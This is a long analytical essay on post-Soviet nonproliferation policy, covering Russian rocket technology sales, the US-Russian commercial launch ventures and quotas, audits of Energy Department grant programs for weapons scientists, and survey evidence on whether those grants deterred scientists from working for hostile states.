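Russian and Indian officials said the engines were useful only for peaceful purposes. A group of 60 scientists, many of them American, agreed, pointing out that liquid hydrogen cannot sit in a missile ready for launch and that no country had ever used a hydrogen engine in a ballistic missile. *Moscow News* blamed an American aerospace lobby that wanted to protect jobs. Koptev gave this suspicion some support when he told parliament that canceling the transfer would also remove a potential competitor to Russia and the United States in the launch market.

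The Office of Technology Assessment accepted part of the scientists' argument, noting that weapons must be ready at all times and that cryogenic engines take a long time to prepare. But it had "no question" that some of the technology could help a country develop long-range missiles, and it explained that Washington worried mainly about the know-how, less about the engines. The American case was stronger under the MTCR rules, which put rocket engines in the most sensitive category above a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1.1 million newton-seconds, whatever their fuel. According to The Week, the Russian stage exceeded that limit fifty times over.

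Some of the know-how may have reached India before the settlement. In July 1993 Glavkosmos claimed it had already transferred about 80 percent of the technology, though an American diplomatic source said India could not complete the engines without the rest. That September, Indian space scientists claimed they had received drawings of the engine from Russian experts, according to the Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. Neither claim is reliable on its own, because Glavkosmos wanted to keep its contract and the Indian scientists had pride at stake.

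India's slow progress afterwards suggests that it still lacked much of what it needed. In 1994 the Indian government approved 3.35 billion rupees, about $108 million, to develop its own engine and test it by the end of 1998, according to the Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*. India did not successfully fly its own cryogenic stage until January 2014. Money and management may explain some of the delay, but a delay is also what one would expect if the drawings, supposing India had them, did not include the tacit knowledge needed to build the engine.

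The delay of some fifteen years did less for missile control than its length suggests, because India's long-range missiles use solid fuel. The settlement mainly held back Indian satellite launches. Washington gained more from Russia's promise to follow the MTCR everywhere else. The India sale was an easy first test of that promise because it was a single public contract with a state exporter, and Yeltsin could change it by replacing his negotiators. Quiet sales by individual institutes were harder for Moscow to find and stop. In 1996, while NASA was still paying Russia, reports emerged that Russian organizations were helping Iran build missiles.

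## The case for commercial work: the rocket joint ventures

Research grants and NASA contracts lasted only as long as Congress funded them. Supporters of the rocket ventures thought commercial customers would be steadier, since satellite companies would keep buying Russian launches as long as the rockets were cheap and reliable. They also expected managers to be more careful, because a factory that depended on Western orders could lose them all if it sold missile parts to Iran.

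Wilbur Trafton, who ran Lockheed's venture with Khrunichev and Energia, made this case at a Senate hearing in July 1999. He claimed that the venture gave 100,000 Russian engineers, scientists and technicians a regular paycheck and had sent about $1.5 billion to Russia (U.S. Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Has the Russian Space Launch Quota Achieved Its Purpose?*, 1999). The $1.5 billion is more than six times what the United States appropriated for the science centers in Russia and Ukraine up to May 2001. Trafton wanted the government to lift a limit on his sales, so he had a reason to choose large numbers. But Walter Slocombe of the Defense Department, who was defending the limit, accepted the reasoning. He said that sanctions would have "real bite" for a firm with a large American business, and that its engineers were better off with legitimate work.

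### International Launch Services

Lockheed held 51 percent of the 1993 venture, which had the exclusive right to sell launches worldwide on the Proton rocket, built by Khrunichev. In 1995 Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta, which sold launches on the American Atlas rocket, and the merged company set up International Launch Services (ILS) to market both rockets. The Moscow Times' *Russian Space Center Eyes Lockheed Stakes* reported that Lockheed and the 1993 venture owned ILS in equal parts, which gave Lockheed an interest of about three-quarters.

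Each Proton launch brought in about $70 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to End Limit on Russian Space Launches*. International Launch Services (ILS) had launched 37 commercial Protons by September 2006, according to Lockheed Martin (2006). ILS's *ILS Ownership Changes Frank McKenna Appointed President* put the number of commercial Proton launches at 43, perhaps because it included some that ILS had not sold. At $70 million each, total revenue would be $2.6 billion to $3 billion.

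The claim of 100,000 jobs is harder to believe. If the venture had spent all of the $1.5 billion on wages, each worker would have received about $15,000 over six years, or some $200 a month, roughly what a senior scientist earned from a half-time ISTC grant. But the money also had to pay for metal, fuel and the launch site. Trafton's figure probably counted everyone at Khrunichev, Energia and their suppliers whose factory did some work on Proton, and the venture could have paid only part of the salary for many of them.

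The venture's by-laws required the Russian partners to comply with nonproliferation agreements. Whenever the State Department published a new list of sanctioned organizations, ILS asked its partners whether they had ever dealt with any organization on it, and Trafton said they always answered no. This was a weak check because the partners were answering for themselves. But John Holum of the State Department, who also defended the limit on sales, said the government knew of no wrongdoing by Khrunichev or Energia.

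A venture whose main partners had clean records could still send money, through its suppliers, to an organization that Washington distrusted. When Lockheed wanted to advance $25 million to modernize the Russian factory that made its RD-180 rocket engines, the State Department took more than a year to examine the request. It told Lockheed that one proposed equipment supplier, the Moscow Aviation Institute, might not be allowed to take part.

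### Sea Launch and the smaller ventures

Boeing and its partners founded Sea Launch in 1995, and the venture brought in Ukraine. Boeing owned 40 percent, Energia 25 percent, the Norwegian shipbuilder Kvaerner 20 percent, and Ukraine's Yuzhnoye design bureau and Yuzhmash factory 15 percent between them. Yuzhmash built the first two stages of the Zenit rocket, Energia supplied the third, and Kvaerner converted an oil rig into a launch platform. Crews loaded the rocket in Long Beach, California, and sailed to the equator, where the Earth's rotation adds the most speed to a launch.

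The Ukrainian partners were among the most likely targets for foreign buyers. Bertsch and Zaborsky, in *Bringing Ukraine Into the MTCR*, described Ukraine's missile production capacity as one of the largest in the world. Yuzhmash had built the SS-18, the heaviest Soviet nuclear missile. Ukrainian export officials told Zaborsky that China had approached the factory many times for rocket technology and that they had refused the licenses (*Economics vs. Nonproliferation*, 2000). Newspapers also reported Ukrainian missile deals with Libya, Iran and Iraq, though not all of these reports were well founded.

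Sea Launch flew a test rocket in March 1999 and its first commercial satellite that October. By May 2014 it had launched 36 rockets, 32 of them successfully. If it charged roughly as much as ILS, the 35 commercial flights would have brought in about $2.5 billion. Technology could also pass from west to east. In 1998 Boeing agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty for breaking US export rules in its dealings with Russia and Ukraine.

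Three smaller ventures sold other rockets:

- **Starsem**, a French-Russian company, marketed the Soyuz.
- **Eurockot**, in which a European company held 51 percent and Khrunichev 49 percent, began commercial launches in 2000 with the Rockot, a converted Soviet missile.
- **Kosmotras**, a project of Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, turned SS-18s into the Dnepr launcher. The Dnepr flew 22 times between 1999 and 2015, at about $29 million a launch.

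Dnepr and Rockot had an extra benefit for arms control because each flight used up a missile.

### The launch quotas

Most commercial satellites were American or had American parts, so they needed a US export license to be shipped to a Russian launch site. The US government used this power to set quotas on how many of them Russia, Ukraine and China could launch. The quotas protected American rocket makers from state-run competitors that could sell below cost. Russia also had to keep its prices close to Western ones. Holum told the Senate hearing that the government had warned Russia in 1993 that the arrangement would depend on how it handled missile exports.

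Zaborsky and International Launch Services' *U.S. Government Allows Quota on Russian Launches to Expire* (2001) agree on how the limit on Russian launches changed. The limit applied through the end of 2000 to launches to geostationary orbit, where most communications satellites go.

| Date | Russian limit | What Washington wanted or cited |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 9 launches | An end to the transfer of rocket technology to India, and compliance with the MTCR |
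| January 1996 | 16, or up to 20 if the market grew | Mainly commercial: Russia had complained of unfair treatment, and American rockets had been failing |
| December 1998 | Frozen at 16 | Action against missile help to Iran |
| July 1999 | 20 | Russia's new export control law |
| December 2000 | No limit | Progress on Iran |

Some accounts give the first limit as eight, probably because they leave out a satellite that President Bush had already agreed to let Russia launch.

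The freeze was a real threat because ILS had already sold more launches than the quota allowed. Russian negotiators replied that if Washington wanted strict export controls, it should raise the limit to 25. In early July 1999 the Russian parliament passed a law with criminal penalties for illegal exports, and by mid-month Clinton had approved four more launches.

Trafton argued that the government was holding his company hostage. ILS had not sold a Proton in open competition since October 1997, when the quota dispute became serious, and the customer in that last sale had insisted on the right to switch to another rocket without penalty. He also complained that Washington had withheld increases that the 1996 agreement made automatic. Catherine Novelli, the trade official at the hearing, answered that the agreement required an average of 24 commercial launches a year worldwide for those increases,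 and the average was only 21. She did not dispute that uncertainty about the quota was hurting his sales.

The policy had a serious weakness. The commercial ventures were supposed to offer steadier work than aid, but Washington could use them as leverage only by making that work less certain. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, objected that the quota punished two Russian firms that had done nothing wrong. Holum answered that no launch already under contract had been refused. He wanted the pressure to fall on the whole industry because, if it fell only on firms with American partners, the others would remain free to help Iran. The Russian government could police all the firms, he argued, so the quota had to put pressure on it.

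Holum seems right about who had to act, and there is some evidence that Koptev felt the pressure. Koptev, still head of the Russian Space Agency, negotiated the plan to end help for Iran's missiles, and he wanted the quota abolished, according to SpaceWar. Holum called the quota the government's greatest source of influence on Russian export controls, while Slocombe said only that it was a legitimate tool among several. In the same period, Washington imposed trade penalties on ten Russian organizations and redirected half of one aid program away from Russia, so the quota alone cannot explain the new export law. Holum conceded that most of what Russia had offered by July 1999 was "largely verbal".

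Zaborsky concluded that the quotas had given Washington strong leverage at first, but less as it kept using them. Russia had learned to ask for a larger quota in return for better controls. American satellite makers also wanted the limits gone, and they had more influence than rocket makers, since launches brought in less than a tenth of the space industry's revenue. He noted in September 2000 that Russia had made little progress on its promises about Iran. Washington nevertheless let the quota expire on 31 December, citing Russian progress, though a State Department official admitted to being "still concerned".

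Clinton had already ended Ukraine's quota in June 2000 as a reward for good conduct. Under a 1996 agreement, Ukraine could launch up to 20 satellites through 2001, with up to 14 reserved for Sea Launch. Ukraine never came close to the limit, so lifting it was a small concession by Washington and brought Ukraine little immediate business. The Boeing partnership itself was probably a stronger incentive.

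### How the ventures ended

The commercial launch market fell short of expectations. In 2000 Zaborsky cited forecasts of almost 100 commercial launches a year within a decade. By 2001, after two satellite telephone companies had gone bankrupt, the US aviation regulator expected little growth in launches to geostationary orbit and far fewer launches to low orbits.

Lockheed left in 2006, selling its share to a company that Mario Lemme, a longtime consultant to the venture, had set up for the purpose. He told Space.com, in *Lockheed Martin to Sell ILS Stake to Board Member*, that he had bought it solely for its financial prospects. Two years later Khrunichev, the Russian manufacturer, bought the majority stake in the sales company from him, as GPS Daily reported in *Khrunichev Purchases Majority Interest in International Launch Services* (2008). Trafton had told the Senate that partnership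 with an American company kept the Russians careful about exports, but the venture no longer had an American partner.

The United States still controlled satellite exports, and it tightened its restrictions on high-technology exports after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Bodner (2014) warned in *U.S. Space Restrictions on Russia May Strike Back* that the new rules could destroy two decades of commercial ties. Proton launches for foreign customers continued for some years, but the rocket was losing its reputation. The Proton-M, the version in use since 2001, had nine failures and two partial failures in 116 flights by February 2026. SpaceX had also begun to carry commercial satellites to high orbits at lower prices.

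In 2019 ILS tried to cut its prices by working more closely with the Russian space agency and Glavkosmos, the firm behind the Indian engine contract. Spaceflight Now's *Proton launch provider ILS embraces closer relationship with Roscosmos* described how billionaires and smaller satellites had transformed the market. The US government then closed off most of the remaining business. According to Akin Gump's *Licenses for Exports to Russia Related to Commercial Space Launches*, a US rule against exporting defense articles to Russia made an exception for commercial launches only until 1 September 2021, almost six months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

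Sea Launch failed as a business before the war in eastern Ukraine divided the countries that built its rocket. A rocket exploded on its platform in January 2007, and the company filed for bankruptcy in June 2009. It emerged in 2010 with an Energia subsidiary owning about 95 percent. Boeing had guaranteed the venture's loans, and in 2013 it sued its Russian and Ukrainian partners for more than $350 million that it said they owed as their share. Sea Launch made its last flight in May 2014, and a federal judge in California ruled for Boeing in 2015. The Russian airline group S7 later bought the company but has launched nothing from the platform.

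The same conflict ended the Dnepr program in 2015, when Russia withdrew from its work with Ukraine. Eurockot has been idle since the 2022 invasion, which also stopped Western customers from using the Soyuz.

Commercial work therefore did not clearly outlast aid. Sea Launch flew for 15 years and ILS sold Protons to foreign customers for a little over two decades, while the ISTC operated in Moscow for 21 years, from 1994 to 2015. But while the customers stayed, they provided much more money than the grants did.

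### Whom the jobs reached

The ventures employed people who could have helped a foreign missile program. Khrunichev, Energia and Yuzhmash all had experience with military rockets, and a technician who assembled Proton stages had tacit knowledge that a missile buyer could use.

But the Russian firms that worried Washington most in the late 1990s were not Lockheed's partners. Holum told the senators that the missile technology reaching Iran came from "other companies in Russia". The venture may have kept the partners honest, or Lockheed may have picked firms with little reason to cheat, since Trafton said the company had considered the risk of proliferation before it signed. He also predicted that if the venture collapsed, Khrunichev would soon find a French partner. A company with that choice was in a much better position than an institute with no product that Western customers wanted.

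Customers had no reason to seek out the institutes that were worst off. Russian police had stopped specialists from the Makeyev bureau on their way to North Korea in 1992, but the bureau had no share in either venture. The grants could more easily reach nuclear and biological weapons scientists, who got nothing from satellite launches.

Yuzhmash is the best example of a venture reaching the right people, because foreign buyers were courting it. Zaborsky was too generous in 2000 in calling Ukraine's record "irreproachable" since it agreed to join the MTCR in 1998. In 2005 Ukraine's prosecutor general confirmed that arms dealers had smuggled 18 Soviet-made cruise missiles to Iran and China around 2001. The missiles came from old military stocks, which Boeing's contracts with a rocket factory could not protect.

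## The case against: subsidy, wrong recipients and weak targets

Unlike the satellite companies, the grant programs had to reach particular people, and critics in Congress argued that they were failing. These critics said that American money let Russia spend its own on weapons, and that officials counted the scientists they had paid instead of those who had left weapons work. Some of the money went to institutes that were working for Iran. The critics focused mostly on two US Department of Energy programs. The best evidence comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004), which audited the larger program in 1999 and 2007.

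### The Energy Department's two programs

From 1994 the department ran Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) through the American nuclear laboratories. A laboratory such as Los Alamos would propose a project with a Russian or Ukrainian institute, and the pay reached the scientists' bank accounts through the ISTC, its sister center in Kyiv or an American foundation. Many early projects had no business partner, because the department wanted to reach weapons scientists quickly. Later it required an American company to match its contribution, in cash or in staff time and equipment, and hoped the company would turn the research into a product and give the scientists permanent work. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), the department had spent about $309 million by then and listed 929 projects, including draft and finished ones, at about 200 institutes.

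The Nuclear Cities Initiative was also meant to help Russia shrink its weapons complex faster. GAO found Western companies reluctant to invest in the closed cities, partly because the scientists had no experience of business. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) put the program's spending by December 2000 at $15.9 million. American laboratories had spent $10.7 million of that in the United States, and only $4.7 million had paid for work in Russia. The program ended in September 2006, after its agreement with Russia expired without being renewed.

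### The subsidy argument

The subsidy argument rests on fungibility: outside money for one purpose frees the recipient's own money for another. Suppose the Russian government plans to spend $10 million on salaries at a weapons laboratory, and American grants then cover $1 million of them. The government can cut its own contribution to $9 million and spend the difference on warheads without reducing anyone's pay. Better auditing would not prevent this, because an auditor would find that every American dollar had paid for civilian research.

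GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that some scientists receiving IPP money were still working on Russia's weapons of mass destruction. Waller (1999), in *Subsidizing Russia's nuclear scientists*, went further and wrote that the program had paid the salaries of people who were modernizing Russia's nuclear arsenal and developing illegal chemical weapons. GAO's more careful finding would also fit a scientist who spent half the week on civilian research with an American grant and the other half on weapons with a Russian salary. But the subsidy problem is greatest in that arrangement, because the grant makes it cheaper for Russia to keep him. GAO also warned that some projects might have accidentally given Russia defense-related information. It expected the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which could cost $600 million over five years, to be "a subsidy program for Russia for many years".

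The grants could also help a weapons institute without freeing any state money, because an institute that cannot pay its staff shrinks and loses its best young people. In 2007 officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed said that IPP money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, some of whom might otherwise have emigrated to the United States or other Western countries. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Thompson Releases Report on Russian WMD Scientists* (2008) quotes the committee's chairman, the Michigan Democrat John Dingell, as saying the findings raised the question whether the program had "perversely funded a younger generation of weapons scientists".

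The grants freed state money only to the extent that Russia would otherwise have paid for the same research. When the government left weapons scientists unpaid for two months in 1993, a grant would mostly have replaced pay they were not receiving. By 2007 Russia had more than $113 billion in a stabilization fund and could easily have paid for the research itself, but it also did not need American grants to build warheads.

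The sums were also small. Institutes across the former Soviet Union received $23.7 million from IPP up to June 1998, or about $5 million a year, while NASA paid Russia roughly $800 million between 1994 and 1998. Displacement is therefore a bigger concern with the space station than with IPP.

The charge that grants kept weapons institutes going is harder to dismiss, at least for small institutes. A Kyiv center for electron beam technology got more than half of its funding from IPP, while a large physics institute in Kharkiv got no more than 2 percent. Whether this was a fault depends on the program's purpose. A scientist who stayed in a Russian weapons laboratory was a success if the aim was to keep Russian scientists from working for Iran, but if the aim was also to shrink the Russian weapons complex, the United States had paid to preserve it.

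### Money that stayed in the United States

According to Internet Scout, the 1999 audit covered 79 projects at 15 Russian defense institutes. GAO found that $39.8 million of the $63.5 million IPP had spent by June 1998, or 63 percent, had stayed in the United States, mostly at Energy Department laboratories. The other 37 percent went to the institutes. GAO could not tell how much of that reached scientists, because the institutes first took out overhead, taxes and fees. The large American share weakens the charge that IPP subsidized Russian weapons work, since money spent at American laboratories did not free up Russian funds for weapons.

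Congress responded by capping the laboratories' share at 35 percent of the program's funds, a limit that appears in *50 USC 2562*. The same provision barred IPP from supplementing the pay of people who were working on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver them. It also barred payments to people who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or their missiles. According to GAO, the ban on current weapons work did not cover nuclear weapons. Most IPP projects involved nuclear specialists, so Congress left the largest part of the subsidy complaint unaddressed.

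The department corrected much of what the first audit had criticized. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, his testimony for GAO, Robinson (2008) told a House subcommittee that the department had carried out the 1999 recommendations. Libya was an exception to the new spending pattern. By May 2007, about $910,000 of the $934,000 IPP had spent on projects there had gone to American laboratories. The department replied that the cap applied to the program as a whole and that Libya paid its own scientists. The wording of the law supports that reading of the cap, but the department's own guidance applied it to each project.

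### Scientists reached and scientists moved

By April 2007 the department claimed to have engaged more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and to have helped create 2,790 long-term private jobs. GAO tested both numbers. Its auditors chose 207 of the 929 projects by judgment, partly on criteria the department had recommended, and found usable payment records for 97 of them. Those records covered 6,453 people, who each had to declare any weapons experience to be paid.

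More than half of them, 3,472 people, claimed no such experience, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. The department's rule required at least 60 percent of a project's staff to have relevant experience from before 1991, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. The participants also included 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were at most 21 when the Soviet Union dissolved. Some of them may also be among the 3,472.

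GAO warned that its sample could not be taken to represent the whole program. But even if everyone outside the sample had worked on Soviet weapons, the people in it who claimed no weapons experience would still make up about a fifth of the department's total of 16,770 people.

The department disagreed, saying that financial records for all its projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and received most of the money. GAO had no way to check this and doubted that the department could have analyzed all the records in the time it took to comment. Officials at one laboratory also said that participants in its project had been told not to discuss their weapons work, so the declarations would miss some specialists. This is plausible, since Russia refused to supply résumés and three laboratory officials believed that Russian law forbade them to ask participants about their backgrounds.

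But the same secrecy kept the department from verifying its own, higher count. One laboratory official was confident that a $250,000 project supported former biological weapons scientists. But in July 2007 the Russian project leader told GAO that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons, and the department canceled the project that month. The department reviewed another proposal with 27 participants, and that project eventually paid 152.

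The department answered that no rule excluded the younger scientists, and that projects sometimes needed them in order to succeed commercially and so attract the older specialists. Officials at Lawrence Livermore, one of the two main American weapons laboratories, added that weapons knowledge passes from one generation to the next. That is a serious point, since much of the knowledge is tacit. But it would also justify paying every new generation indefinitely, and the department told GAO in 2007 that it did not need a plan for ending the program.

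The job figures were weaker than the count of scientists. Of the 2,790 jobs, 898 were part-time, and the department relied on unaudited reports from companies and institutes. One institute could confirm at most 160 of 350 reported jobs. A company claimed 250 jobs at two institutes, but at one of them, the Scientific Research Institute of Measuring Systems in Nizhny Novgorod, production had not begun and nobody had changed jobs. Most of the 510 jobs credited to a project on thorium reactor fuel had depended on a separate Energy Department contract, and at most 12 people still did related work.

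The department said it had since confirmed the figure of 350, and that GAO had turned down the institute's offer of further documents. GAO replied that institute officials had told its auditors the figure did not come from them. The department also defended counting part-time jobs, arguing that they tied scientists to civilian work. Part-time jobs are a fair measure of engagement but a poor measure of redirection, since a part-time employee could still work at a weapons institute. Without them, the department's claim falls to 1,892 jobs after 13 years.

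The department's targets had the same flaw. It aimed to engage 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015, a figure based on a 1991 estimate that 60,000 people were at risk. In 2006 it accepted that the number had fallen to about 35,000, but it kept the target. Even a target based on the right number would not have shown whether the department was paying the scientists a hostile buyer would most want.

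GAO also doubted that Russia still needed the program. A senior official of the Russian atomic energy agency said that it was no longer relevant, and officials at 14 of the 22 institutes said that salaries now arrived regularly. The department was running 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered ready to do without American help. GAO's weaker evidence included a Ukrainian institute's $500,000 renovation, with a marble foyer. The department pointed out that a former employee who had prospered in the West had paid for it, so the renovation doesn't show that the institute could pay its scientists.

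### Why the agencies settled for engagement

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, explained in an article for the Arms Control Association why programs meant to move people out of weapons work ended up paying for short-term research. She studied five American programs at the Defense, State and Energy departments, all of which originally aimed to create permanent civilian jobs. Engaging scientists in short-term research first made sense, because they needed money at once and business partners took time to find. But IPP and the science centers kept measuring how many people they engaged even after they had strategies for creating jobs. They could tell a skeptical Congress that they had engaged tens of thousands of people, while the number of jobs never exceeded a few thousand. Neither program counted the jobs accurately or checked how many still existed years later.

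Each department also relied on its usual procedures. The Defense Department chose commercial partners by lowest bid, so firms with no experience of Russia won contracts, and many proposed that weapons plants make low-technology consumer goods. One scientist compared this to asking Los Alamos to make baby diapers. The State Department concentrated on keeping the science centers' funders in agreement. When the Moscow center opened its grants to outside sponsors to create jobs, US government agencies supplied more than 90 percent of the money, mostly for short research contracts.

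The Energy Department's laboratories often divided IPP's money according to their own preferences and ignored requests from headquarters for better records. Headquarters kept control of the Nuclear Cities Initiative, and the laboratories, which had little to gain from it, supported it weakly and sometimes attacked it.

According to Weiner, this drift changed who got paid. The main worry was older specialists, whose pay had collapsed and whose skills did not suit the new economy. Research projects had more use for younger people who expected to stay in the Russian complex. She thought these younger people posed little risk, but GAO argued that recruiting them could prolong the risk. The shortage of jobs also made Russian security officials suspect that the Americans had come to spy. Russia cooperated less, which gave American skeptics another reason to doubt the programs.

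Weiner's explanation fits the record well, because similar habits appear in three departments with different staff and budgets. But none of the five programs was free of these habits, and we cannot tell how many more jobs better management would have produced. Weiner accepts that weapons plants are hard to convert anywhere, and harder in a country new to markets. She also defended the programs against some of their auditors. GAO investigated the Nuclear Cities Initiative twice in its first few years, before its projects could reasonably have produced much.

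### Payments to institutes working on Bushehr

In February 2008, while Russia was building Iran's first nuclear power reactor at Bushehr, Dingell and Bart Stupak, who chaired the committee's investigations panel, charged that two institutes with IPP money were working on it. One, the Nizhny Novgorod institute in GAO's audit of jobs, had IPP projects worth $2.65 million, and its own presentation described work on control systems for Bushehr. The other, which built reactors, had installed pumps and ventilation equipment there and had two projects worth about $1 million each. These figures come from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Department of Energy Program Funds Russian Nuclear Work in Iran* (2008), while Physics Today's *DOE aid to Russian weapons scientists said to abet Iran* (2008) put the total at $3.4 million.

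Dingell accused the administration of complaining about proliferation in Iran and then financing it with taxpayers' money. He and Stupak argued that support for such institutes could help Iran acquire technology with uses beyond power generation. Arnaudo reported in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that, at a hearing on 7 February, Dingell asked Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman whether the money went to particular contracts or to the institutes' overhead. Bodman admitted that he did not know. The question mattered because overhead pays for buildings and staff that an Iranian contract can also use. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether the payments broke a 2005 law against direct or indirect nuclear assistance to state sponsors of terrorism, and Bodman did not know that either.

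Bodman defended the program, saying that several agencies vetted every project and that scientists received money only after delivering a product. He added that Russia would take back the reactor's spent fuel, making it harder for Iran to extract plutonium. But he conceded "inconsistencies" with the State Department, which had called Bushehr a cover for buying weapons technology. *US aid for Russia linked to Iran* (2008), a news story copied on the blog War On You, reports that Dingell and Stupak acknowledged having no evidence that any scientist in the program had worked on Iranian projects.

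Arms control advocates thought the affair was a distraction. Iran Nuclear Watch's *House Committee Misdirects Debate on Proliferation Prevention Initiative* (2008) pointed out that GAO's report had not raised the diversion of funds to Bushehr. It also noted that the Bush administration had dropped its opposition to the reactor in 2007, partly to win Russian support for sanctions on Iran. Weiner wrote that critics used the Bushehr connection "inaccurately" to argue that the United States was funding Iran's weapons program. She attributed the criticism to GAO, but it came from the House committee.

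Weiner was right about the strongest version of the charge, since nobody showed that American money paid for Iranian weapons or even for the reactor. The narrower complaint holds up, because the department gave nonproliferation money to institutes that were also working for Iran and did not make them choose. Congress had forbidden IPP to fund any institute that the energy secretary found to have had contacts about weapons of mass destruction with a country of concern, but work on a power reactor that Russia had sold openly probably did not count as such a contact.

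### What the access was worth

IPP also defended engagement on the grounds that it gave access to closed institutes, as the ISTC's supporters had. On that view, a project could be worth its cost even when few participants had weapons experience and none left their institutes. In its reply to GAO, the department said it would continue to use the judgment of laboratory experts who had been inside the institutes. GAO's 2000 report on biological weapons described a plan for American experts living in Russia to monitor projects at the institutes, if Russia allowed it.

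Managers of IPP, the Nuclear Cities Initiative and the science centers asked separately to see the same sites and people, which led some Russians to suspect "nuclear tourism" and spying.

The department also made poor use of the information available to it. The Nizhny Novgorod institute had described its Bushehr work in its own presentation. Yet Dingell said in a later statement from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that, in some cases, department officials had apparently not known about institutes' nuclear work with Iran until the projects were over. Dingell was a critic, but Weiner gives a reason to believe him. Apart from some staff who dealt with biological weapons, the American programs never drew up a joint list of Soviet weapons experts or institutes. What one American learned on a visit might never have reached the official who approved the next grant.

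## Did the grants change what scientists were willing to do?

GAO's auditors checked who had received American money and who had found a civilian job, but not whether the money had served its purpose of making scientists less willing to work for Iran. Deborah Ball, a national security analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, asked Russian scientists about this in 2002 and 2003. About one in five said they would consider working in a hostile state, and those with Western grants were half as likely to say so as those without. This is the most direct evidence that the programs worked, so it matters how much of the difference the grants caused.

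### The survey of 602 scientists

Ball and Gerber questioned 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes across Russia. Ball presented the results in a December 2004 lecture, which the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* summarizes. The two then published them in an academic journal as *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005).

The central question was whether a scientist would consider moving to North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq to work in their own field. The work did not have to involve weapons, so a biologist who said yes may have had a university post in mind. Other questions covered which grants scientists had applied for, how responsible they felt for the uses of their research, and how they had adapted after state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994.

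| Respondents | Would consider working in one of the four states |
|---|---|
| All | 21% |
| Had received a Western grant (50% of the sample) | 12% |
| Had applied without success (12%) or never applied (38%) | 25% |

The three percentages are slightly inconsistent, because two equal halves at 12 and 25 percent average 18.5 percent. Ball probably took the overall figure from a slightly different tabulation. Ball and Gerber's conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* (2005), reports that Russian grants, by contrast, did not lower scientists' willingness to go.

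Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing than the rest. Most respondents felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their work, and a majority approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to take jobs abroad. Sixty-one percent said that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more research with non-military uses.

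A later paper on the same 602 people, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, found that the younger ones were more likely to hold individualistic norms and less likely to feel a duty to society. Sharon Weiner, who thought the younger participants in the American programs posed little risk, may have underestimated that risk. But people too young to have worked in the Soviet weapons complex also had less weapons knowledge to sell.

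Ball concluded that "the programs work" and that Western governments should keep funding them. Her and Gerber's sponsors had an interest in that conclusion. The State Department's ISTC program paid for the survey to evaluate its own grants, and Ball's laboratory belonged to the Energy Department, which ran IPP. Both main findings, that a large threat remained and that the grants worked, supported the case for more funding.

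### How much of the gap the grants caused

The 13-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each half of the sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 19 points. It should probably be wider, because the respondents came from only twenty institutes and colleagues tend to think alike.

Selection is a much more serious problem, since the grants weren't awarded at random. A scientist who read English, published abroad and knew American colleagues was more likely to apply for a Western grant and more likely to win one. The same person probably had little interest in working for North Korea to begin with. If so, some grant holders would have refused such work without a grant, and the programs deserve no credit for those refusals.

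Winners of Russian grants were no less willing to leave than scientists without them. This makes it slightly less likely that ability explains why winners of Western grants were less willing, since scientists who win grants of any kind are probably abler than those who don't. It also makes it less likely that extra income alone changed people's minds, unless the Russian grants were too small to matter. But Western grants may still have gone to people who already leaned toward the West. Contact with Western colleagues, which the National Research Council committee believed made scientists harder to recruit, is another possible explanation.

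A better test would compare the winners with applicants the programs turned down, since both groups wanted Western money. But the sample had only about 70 unsuccessful applicants, and the 25 percent figure combines them with about 230 people who never applied.

The answers may also exaggerate the gap. Scientists with a Western grant had reason to tell Western researchers what their sponsors hoped to hear, and those without one had some reason to sound tempted if they thought worry in Washington would bring more grants.

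The survey also missed many of the people the grants were for. The Ministry of Atomic Energy would not let Ball's researchers into its institutes, so nobody at Arzamas-16 or Chelyabinsk-70 took part. Most of the ISTC's participants came from nuclear weapons work, but the 12 percent figure comes mostly from other kinds of scientists.

The Russian sociologist Valentin Tikhonov was able to survey specialists in five of the closed cities, including the two main weapons laboratories under their new names, Sarov and Snezhinsk, and at three missile enterprises. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001) reports that more than 62 percent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month, but only 14 percent of the experts wanted to work outside Russia and 6 percent would have gone "any place at all". One respondent explained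 that "the main thing is that I should be paid money".

The missile specialists were more willing to leave. A quarter wanted to emigrate, and 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex. Ball and Gerber's figure was the same, but the questions differed, because "another country" could mean France as easily as Iran. Tikhonov's results also raise a doubt about where the money went, since few of the ISTC's participants were missile specialists. His published results don't compare people with and without grants, so they cannot show whether the ISTC's money reduced the wish to leave.

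### The Soros emergency grants

A different program makes it easier to separate the effect of a grant from who received it. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would spend $100 million over two years to support former Soviet scientists through a new International Science Foundation. Its first program paid $500 in cash, about a year's salary for many scientists, to every applicant who met its conditions. Applicants had to have published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988, and to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992 and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. The foundation paid within four months and did not check what the recipients did.

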